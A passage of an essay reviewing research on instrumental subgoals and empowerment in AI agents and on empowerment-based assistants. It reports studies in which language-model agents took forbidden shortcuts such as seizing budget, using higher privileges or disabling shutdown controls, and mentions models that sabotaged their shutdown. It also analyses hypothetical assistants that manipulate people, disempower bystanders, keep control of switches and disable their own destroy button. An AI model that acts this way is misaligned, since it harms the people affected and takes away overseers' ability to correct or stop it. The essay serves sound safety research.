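The study's most direct evidence of subgoals comes from children talking to themselves. Remarks such as "I need meat!" and "I need to mine some stuff" pass the representation test about as clearly as we could hope. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who phrased more of their remarks as goals unlocked many more achievements (a correlation of 0.8), though the sample is tiny and the analysis was exploratory. We also don't know whether a child who wanted meat would have kept gathering it if their character no longer needed to eat.

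### Skills as stored subgoals

Some artificial agents store subgoals because their designers gave them somewhere to put them. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, builds on empowerment but replaces sequences of actions with learned skills. The agent picks a skill $z$ in a starting state $s_0$, follows it, and ends in a state $s_f$. Training increases the mutual information

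$$I(Z; S_f \mid s_0) = H(Z \mid s_0) - H(Z \mid S_f, s_0),$$

which is high when the agent has many skills and an observer could tell from the end state which one it used. Calculating this exactly is hard, so a second neural network learns to guess the skill. If $q$ is the probability it gives to the right answer and $p$ is the probability with which the agent picked that skill, the skill earns a reward of $\log q - \log p$.

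Suppose the agent chooses evenly among four skills. If each one leads to a different room, the network can always tell which skill was used, and each skill earns 2 bits. If two of them lead to the same room, the network can only guess between them, and each earns only 1 bit. Training therefore pushes the skills towards different destinations. In the office building, one skill might become "go to the seventh floor", which would have to include fetching the keycard.

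*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023), by Levy and colleagues, makes the subgoals more explicit. Each skill aims at a particular goal state, and a higher level of the agent chooses goals for the level below. A single high-level choice, such as earning a degree, can then cover many lower-level steps.

These skills pass the representation test. A stored skill persists, but it affects behaviour only when the agent selects it. When the lift breaks, for example, the agent still knows how to fetch a keycard. The subgoal becomes a lasting goal only if the agent keeps selecting the skill after it has stopped being useful, which depends on how the agent chooses among skills and how quickly it relearns.

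*Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for an agent that keeps its own store of knowledge flexible. The store is a library of small programs, which can include policies, values and goals. The agent combines, edits and deletes these programs so that it could reliably turn the library into many different libraries later. A new program enters only if it has proved useful in some task. After that, a goal could stay in the library because it is easy to adapt, even if the task it came from never comes up again. The paper illustrates the idea with programs for playing melodies but reports no experiments, so we don't know which goals such an agent would keep.

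### Keys without chests

The standard example of a subgoal that persisted after it stopped being useful comes from an agent with an ordinary task. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to open chests in a maze. Each chest needed a key, and during training there were fewer keys than chests, so picking up every available key was a good strategy. According to Thorstad, the agent collected keys and neglected the chests in new mazes with plenty of keys. It kept collecting keys even when it had one for every chest and more were no use for its original task.

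This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that works in training but produces the wrong behaviour elsewhere. It could also happen to an option-maximiser that learns from rewards instead of recalculating its number of options each time. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for the number of options it has, and a keycard opens the lift in every training building. Valuing keycards and valuing options then produce the same behaviour and rewards, so training doesn't favour either goal. Researchers could test for this by training such an agent, disabling the lifts, and measuring how long it keeps fetching keycards.

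Thorstad accepts that simple agents can acquire goals in this way but doubts that language models will. They train on text covering nearly all areas of human knowledge, and he expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as systems encounter a wider range of situations. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and leave the chests closed. It replied that hoarding keys would be counterproductive because the game rewards opening chests.

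That shows how a model answers questions about keys, but it may act differently when it sees one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the detour test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs.

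The model mostly passes the second half of the test, because it collected the key only 17% of the time when the key no longer helped it reach the goal, down from 100%. The remaining 17% is harder to interpret. About 97% of the model's moves were still optimal, so it rarely went far out of its way, but three quarters of its mistakes took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71% against 76%).

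Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training data that keys usually mean progress in games, and that the instructions don't always override this association. If so, Thorstad's argument from broad training has a weakness, because broad training also teaches a model what people usually want. But a mild attraction to keys is very different from ignoring the chests, and a more capable model might not have it.

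Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes could recover the approximate positions of the agent and the goal square, and some of the next few moves. The grids in this test had no keys, so these results don't show whether the model represents "get the key" as a subgoal. Editing single layers at the places where the probes had read this information did not change the model's behaviour.

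### Language-model agents at work

Language-model agents learn from human text and from training on particular tasks, and then carry out tasks that users give them. They aren't option-maximisers, so if one acquires money or access, it is most likely because these help with its task. Researchers can still use such agents to test whether instrumental behaviour disappears when it stops being useful.

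In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like jobs on a computer. Each job had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget, submitting work through an account with higher privileges, or disabling a control that would shut a machine down. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

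Each condition covered 210 runs, and these four are the most informative:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows serve as the second half of the detour test. With permission held fixed, the models almost stopped taking the shortcut when it no longer helped. Telling them that success was critical made no difference, so their behaviour depended much more on what the shortcut could achieve than on how urgent the task sounded.

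There is little sign here of a lasting desire for money or access. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that the model was pursuing its task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official procedure first. In the job closest to a long-term goal, a model could leave hidden notes for its future sessions. That job and three others together produced only 13 cases. The runs were short, so they would not have revealed a goal that takes weeks to form or appears only after the task is over.

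Results like these depend heavily on the set-up. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point to earlier tests in which models often sabotaged their own shutdown while solving maths problems. A later analysis found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of that behaviour, because they didn't make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority.

We can also ask how many options such an agent has, whatever its goals. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song et al., 2025) defines *effective empowerment* as the mutual information between an agent's actions and what happens later, averaged over the states the agent visits. Unlike standard empowerment, it depends on how the agent actually chooses its actions.

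The difference between effective and standard empowerment matters for a credential such as a password. Suppose a website has two public pages and sixteen that require a login. An agent that picks evenly between the public pages has 1 bit of effective empowerment. If it logs in and picks evenly among the sixteen, it has 4 bits. If it logs in but always opens the same page, its effective empowerment is 0 bits, although its standard empowerment is still at least 4. Login access raises effective empowerment only if the agent uses it in varied ways. Even then, a higher score wouldn't show that the agent had wanted access, because Song and colleagues propose the measure as a proxy for capability, and a capable agent would score well with almost any goal.

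### Choosing uses options up

The agents in these examples all hold on to a goal for too long, whereas a pure option-maximiser might never settle on anything. Committing to one future means giving up others, which is why the greedy empowerment agent kept putting off its degree. A maximum occupancy agent does use its options, but it also loses by settling on one. If it has 64 graduate jobs to choose from and takes the same one forever, it gives up $\ln 64 \approx 4.2$ nats of variety at every step.

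A temporary goal can still be worthwhile for an agent that plans ahead. For example, a stored intention to finish a degree would stop a student from dropping out just before graduating. After graduating, though, a student who only wants options has no reason to keep the intention.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, combine options with a goal that the designer supplies. Let $Q(s, a^h)$ be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action sequence $a^h$, of length $h$, from state $s$ and then behaves optimally. Goal-directed empowerment is

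$$\max_{p(a^h \mid s)} I(S_{t+h}; A^h_t \mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s, A^h_t)\big] \geq \bar{Q}_s,$$

where $\bar{Q}_s$ is the lowest acceptable average. In other words, it measures how much control the agent has if it considers only ways of acting that make enough progress towards its goal. In practice, Catenacci Volpi and Polani maximise the mutual information plus $\mu$ times the expected reward. A higher $\mu$ puts more weight on the goal.

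Suppose four routes lead reliably to four different places, and their values for the goal are 0, −1, −1 and −2. The best distribution gives each route a probability proportional to $e^{\mu Q}$, where $Q$ is the route's value and $\mu$ sets how much the goal counts. With $\mu = 0$, the agent ignores the goal and has 2 bits of control. With $\mu = 1$ it has about 1.7 bits, and with $\mu = 4$ only about 0.3, because it nearly always takes the best route. The drop from 2 bits measures how much control the agent gives up to pursue the goal.

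Catenacci Volpi and Polani used a small grid to measure how much empowerment an agent loses by pursuing a goal. The agent lost one unit of reward for each step until it reached the goal. Its two-step empowerment, averaged over all cells, was 1.93 bits without a goal and close to zero when it always took the best path. The loss was largest where few routes were good enough. In open areas, an agent can often make equally good progress in either of two directions, so pursuing a goal reduces its empowerment less.

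A small weight on a goal may not be enough to keep the agent moving towards it. In one maze, the shortest route to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel, where the agent had few options. With the goal's weight $\mu$ set to 0.03, the agent stopped at the entrance, and at 0.04 it went one cell in and stopped again. It went through to the goal only at $\mu = 0.17$. The designer therefore has to find a weight large enough to get the agent through the part of the route where it has the fewest options.

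Keeping options open might still help if the goal is likely to change. In another maze, the agent that valued options took a longer route around a tunnel, while an ordinary agent went straight through. The experimenters moved the goal to a random place after five to eight steps. Over 10,000 runs, the agent that valued options did no worse after the move, and perhaps slightly better. This benefit is modest, especially since the comparison leaves out any reward the agent lost earlier by taking the longer route.

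Catenacci Volpi and Polani also gave the agent a choice of two goals, one behind cells with a penalty and the other behind cells where its moves often misfired. With a lower weight on reward, it accepted the penalty to avoid losing control, while with a higher weight it went through the unreliable cells. In both cases it first travelled up the middle of the grid, where it could still reach either goal, and turned towards one only when waiting longer would have lost it too much reward.

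## When the options belong to someone else

An agent that keeps its own options open has no particular reason to care about anyone else's. Several researchers have therefore proposed building AI systems that maximise people's options instead. Such a system wouldn't need to know what people want, which is hard to learn correctly. But money, energy and access would still help it do this, so it might acquire much the same subgoals as an agent that maximises its own options.

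### A pet behind a fence

The simplest case is a maximum occupancy agent with a pet. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put both in a small arena divided by a fence. The agent can always cross the fence, but the pet can cross only when the agent has opened it with a lever in one corner. The pet moves at random. Its position is part of the agent's state, so its movements add to the entropy of outcomes, which the agent weights by $\beta$.

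With $\beta = 0$, the agent gains nothing from the pet's movements. Pulling the lever is just another action, and the fence is open about half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the agent leaves the fence open nearly all the time, even though giving up the lever reduces the variety of its own actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism.

That description seems too generous, because the agent values the pet's unpredictability rather than its freedom. A pet in the middle of its enclosure has nine moves whether the fence is open or closed, so the fence matters mainly when the pet is next to it. If the fence blocks three of the nine moves, opening it adds $\ln 9 - \ln 6 \approx 0.4$ nats at that step. A pet that always walked straight to its basket would add nothing, however much it wanted to get through. The same term in the formula led agents into the noisy room. To serve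 the pet, the agent would need to count the outcomes the pet can bring about.

### Assistants that give people more control

A robot could count the options of a visitor in the lobby of the office building instead of its own. If the robot fetches the keycard and hands it over, the visitor can take the lift. The robot can help in this way without knowing which floor the visitor wants.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) say they were the first to successfully use the idea behind empowerment to assist real people. Empowerment takes a lot of computation, so they used a less demanding substitute, which measures how widely a person's end states would spread if the person acted at random. Their assistant could not outperform one that already knew the person's goal, but it could help when the goal was hard to infer.

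People don't act at random, however. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead use effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. Their assistant maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(A^H_t; S^+ \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $A^H_t$ is the person's action at time $t$ and $S^+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, with nearer times more likely. The assistant learns to estimate this from experience, and because it maximises a sum over time, it can accept less control for the person now in return for more later. It did better than earlier methods in gridworlds with obstacles, and it also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

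Myers and colleagues prove that, for a far-sighted assistant, higher effective empowerment guarantees the person a higher minimum reward on average. The proof assumes that the person tends to choose better actions, that they can eventually reach every state, and that their possible goals cover all the states evenly. The assumption about goals is demanding, because it means the person is as likely to want to stand in the cupboard as to get to a meeting. The guarantee is also an average over goals, so it does not hold for each particular goal a person might have.

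Effective empowerment is zero for anyone whose choice never varies. An assistant that had only ever served a visitor who always goes to the seventh floor would therefore have no reason to fetch the card. It would fetch the card if it had estimated effective empowerment from many visitors with different destinations.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues apply the idea to language models that help programmers. They start with programs that people have written, cut each one off at a random point, and use a language model to estimate how predictable the rest is. They then train the assistant to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant writes three words and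 stops, leaving the less predictable choice to the programmer.

In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. With a simulated programmer, the method raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a model with ordinary fine-tuning.

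These results suggest that a rough version of the goal can produce a useful assistant. They are weaker evidence for empowerment itself, because the assistant also made 38% fewer suggestions, and people may like being interrupted less. They also provide little evidence about subgoals, because an assistant that only completes text has nothing to acquire.

### Would it be safe to maximise people's options?

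Jacob Cannell's essay, which traces most human drives to empowerment, also proposes a design for safe AI. He argues that an AI "simply needs to empower us" and doesn't need a detailed model of our values. People's values differ and will change, so errors in any model of them will grow over time. Options help with nearly any long-term goal, so if an AI provides as many as it can, people can use them for whatever they come to value.

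Cannell limits this claim to the long term. An assistant that maximised only options would object to an expensive meal, because the money could buy something later. He would therefore add a learned model of people's short-term wants. This brings back some of the value learning that the proposal was meant to avoid, though he expects short-term wants to be much easier to model.

The harder problem is that people use up options on purpose. In the degree example, an agent with a horizon of five steps never studied, because enrolling lowered its count of options. An assistant that counted a student's options the same way would have a reason to keep the student from enrolling.

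Cannell describes a similar result in a study by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an assistant opened doors for another agent without knowing its goal. When the assistant planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel that offered few options but had a large reward at the end. One reader of the essay pointed to another example, a moon-landing game that Du and colleagues had used. When empowerment had too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered instead of landing.

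Cannell replied that hovering is best only for a short-sighted assistant, since a real lander would eventually run out of fuel and crash. That is a good answer for the lander, and a longer horizon also solved the problem in the tunnel. But a longer horizon doesn't help in the degree example, because it caused the waiting there.

Another reader objected that the formula might reward manipulation. An AI could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to a person on Tuesday, which seems fine. But it could instead spend Monday making the person want power more, so that they gather more resources themselves from Tuesday onwards. The person may end up with the same options in both cases.

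In the degree example, suppose the assistant adds up a person's one-step empowerment over the life it predicts for them, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A life in ordinary jobs scores about 23 bits, and a life that begins with the degree scores about 42. One person wants to study but can't afford it, and the assistant pays the fees. Another is happy in an ordinary job, and the assistant manipulates them into wanting to enrol. Both lives now score about 42, so the assistant has the same reason to help the first person as to manipulate the second.

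Changing the horizon only changes the direction of the manipulation. Summed five-step empowerment is higher if a student stays unqualified, so an assistant maximising it has a reason to talk a keen student out of the degree. Whenever the score depends on what the person will choose, the assistant can raise it by influencing that choice.

Cannell answers that an AI more capable than people would find it more effective to create wealth for them directly. This may often be true, but an assistant could still use both methods. Elsewhere in the essay, he expects that "clever words" would be an easy way to steer people towards greater empowerment, and that the AI would eventually want to change some aspects of our minds. He thinks these changes would probably be in our long-term interest. A person who values a quiet life more than influence has good reason to disagree.

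### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that serves one person can also take options away from others. If the building has only one keycard, fetching it for the visitor shuts everyone else out of the lift.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how often an assistant that helps one person disempowers another. Their worlds are grids of 25 cells with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, then get a new one somewhere else. The assistant learns either to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective includes the bystander. Yang and colleagues count the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

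They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

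The definition counts any loss, however small, so chance variation could explain much of the rates near 50%. The 96% rate is much harder to explain that way. Yang and colleagues also looked at how the losses happened in the worst layouts. One assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user.

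Assistants that maximised empowerment did less harm when they could move any box, perhaps because they had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way. When assistants could freeze people, the results for the two objectives differed sharply. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant calculated the user's options on the assumption that the bystander moved at random, so it had less reason to freeze anyone. If so, the empowerment assistant's lower figure depends on how the designers modelled the bystander and doesn't show that empowerment makes assistants considerate.

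One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. The user's assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, and the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer goals. The assistant also has to know what every bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd.

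### Adding up many people's power

A plain sum has another weakness, because it lets large gains for one person outweigh the loss of everything by another. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a different total. They first measure one person's power by the goals that person could achieve:

$$W_h = \log_2 X_h, \qquad X_h = \sum_{g} V_h(g)^{2}.$$

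$V_h(g)$ is the probability that person $h$ would achieve goal $g$ if they had it, allowing for their mistakes and what they know. $X_h$ is roughly the number of goals the person can reliably choose between. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals the person can reliably achieve, so two goals they are certain to achieve are worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth 0 bits.

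This measure deals well with a case from the discussion of Cannell's essay. A reader imagined an assistant that puts a person in front of a box that scrambles their key presses and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. If a thousand different presses reliably lead to a thousand different futures, the person has about 10 bits of empowerment. But if they can't tell which press leads where, they have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the particular future they want. $X_h$ is then 0.001, and their power is about −10 bits.

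Allowing for the person's mistakes also limits how many options the assistant will offer. For a person with rationality $\beta_h$, the best number of options is about $e^{\beta_h} - 1$, or about 19 when $\beta_h = 3$. An assistant that maximised ordinary empowerment would keep adding options even after the person could no longer keep track of them.

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham give the assistant a score that, leaving out a further adjustment for inequality over time, equals

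$$-\sum_h \frac{1}{X_h}.$$

Two people with two options each together score −1. If one of them loses an option and the other gains a million, the score falls slightly below −1, so no gain for one can make up for the other's loss. Freezing a bystander isn't worthwhile either. Reducing the bystander from five options to one lowers the score by 0.8, while giving more options to a user who already has five could raise it by at most 0.2.

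The assistant also maximises this total only softly. It usually takes the best action but sometimes takes others, and the worse an action is, the less likely the assistant is to take it. In the main experiment, it was 32 times as likely to take an action with half the expected loss of another. Heitzig and Potham chose this because any measure of power will miss something, and an assistant that pushed the measure to its limit could seriously damage whatever the measure left out.

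The new total doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate people. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which two people can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of getting what they want. If only one defects, the defector succeeds for certain and the other has a 1/3 chance. When both have accurate beliefs, one defects and the other cooperates, and the score is −10. If the robot makes each of them believe that the other will defect, both cooperate, and the score rises to about −3.6. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for leaving people with false beliefs about each other, but a robot could still change what people want without telling them anything false.

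### What the assistant would acquire for itself

An agent that maximises someone else's options is meant to benefit that person rather than itself, but it still uses many of the same means. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small gridworld where a locked door shut a person in. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it didn't know where the person wanted to go. The key passes the value test because it increases the person's power. To complete the detour test, an experimenter would have to jam the door and see whether the robot left the key alone.

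The robot in that experiment gains nothing lasting for itself, but a robot in another of Heitzig and Potham's examples ends up controlling more than the person does. It opens a series of boxes containing switches, each of which controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on only a minority of the switches. The robot hands those over at once and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that nobody can use would delay the next box. If each box holds two readable switches and three unreadable ones, then after ten boxes the person controls 20 switches and the robot 30. The robot will flip its switches if it has to in order to get at the next box, but otherwise it has no use for them.

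Staying in operation becomes a subgoal too. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It generally leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, since destruction would end its help permanently. In one calculation, a person has 100 options with the robot's help, and at each step has a 0.1% chance of pressing a working destroy button. The robot leaves both buttons working only if the person would still have at least 92 options without its help. So the more useful the robot is, the more reason it has to resist destruction. Heitzig and Potham (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a revised measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They expect the robot to disable even the pause button if people depend heavily enough on the robot.

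They question whether a robot's growing power is a problem if people's power grows too. It may not be, provided that the measure is right and the robot keeps following it. If either condition fails, people face a robot that holds most of the switches and has disabled its destroy button. People may also get little warning. Cannell accepts that an AI serving its own options and one serving ours would make very similar plans at first, because both would begin by gaining resources and abilities.

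A designer can change this by limiting the assistant's own power, for example by subtracting $\lambda$ times that power from its score. If each switch counts as 1 bit, opening a box gives the person 2 bits and the assistant 3, so opening it raises the score only if $\lambda$ is below 2/3. With a higher $\lambda$, the assistant leaves the box shut or takes the time to give away the switches that nobody can read, so the designer has to accept slower help.

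Heitzig and Potham suggest a less direct limit. The designer could make the system plan as though, at any time, it had a small chance of starting to act at random or to *minimise* people's power. It would then treat every switch it held as a danger to the people it served, and a working destroy button as protection for them.
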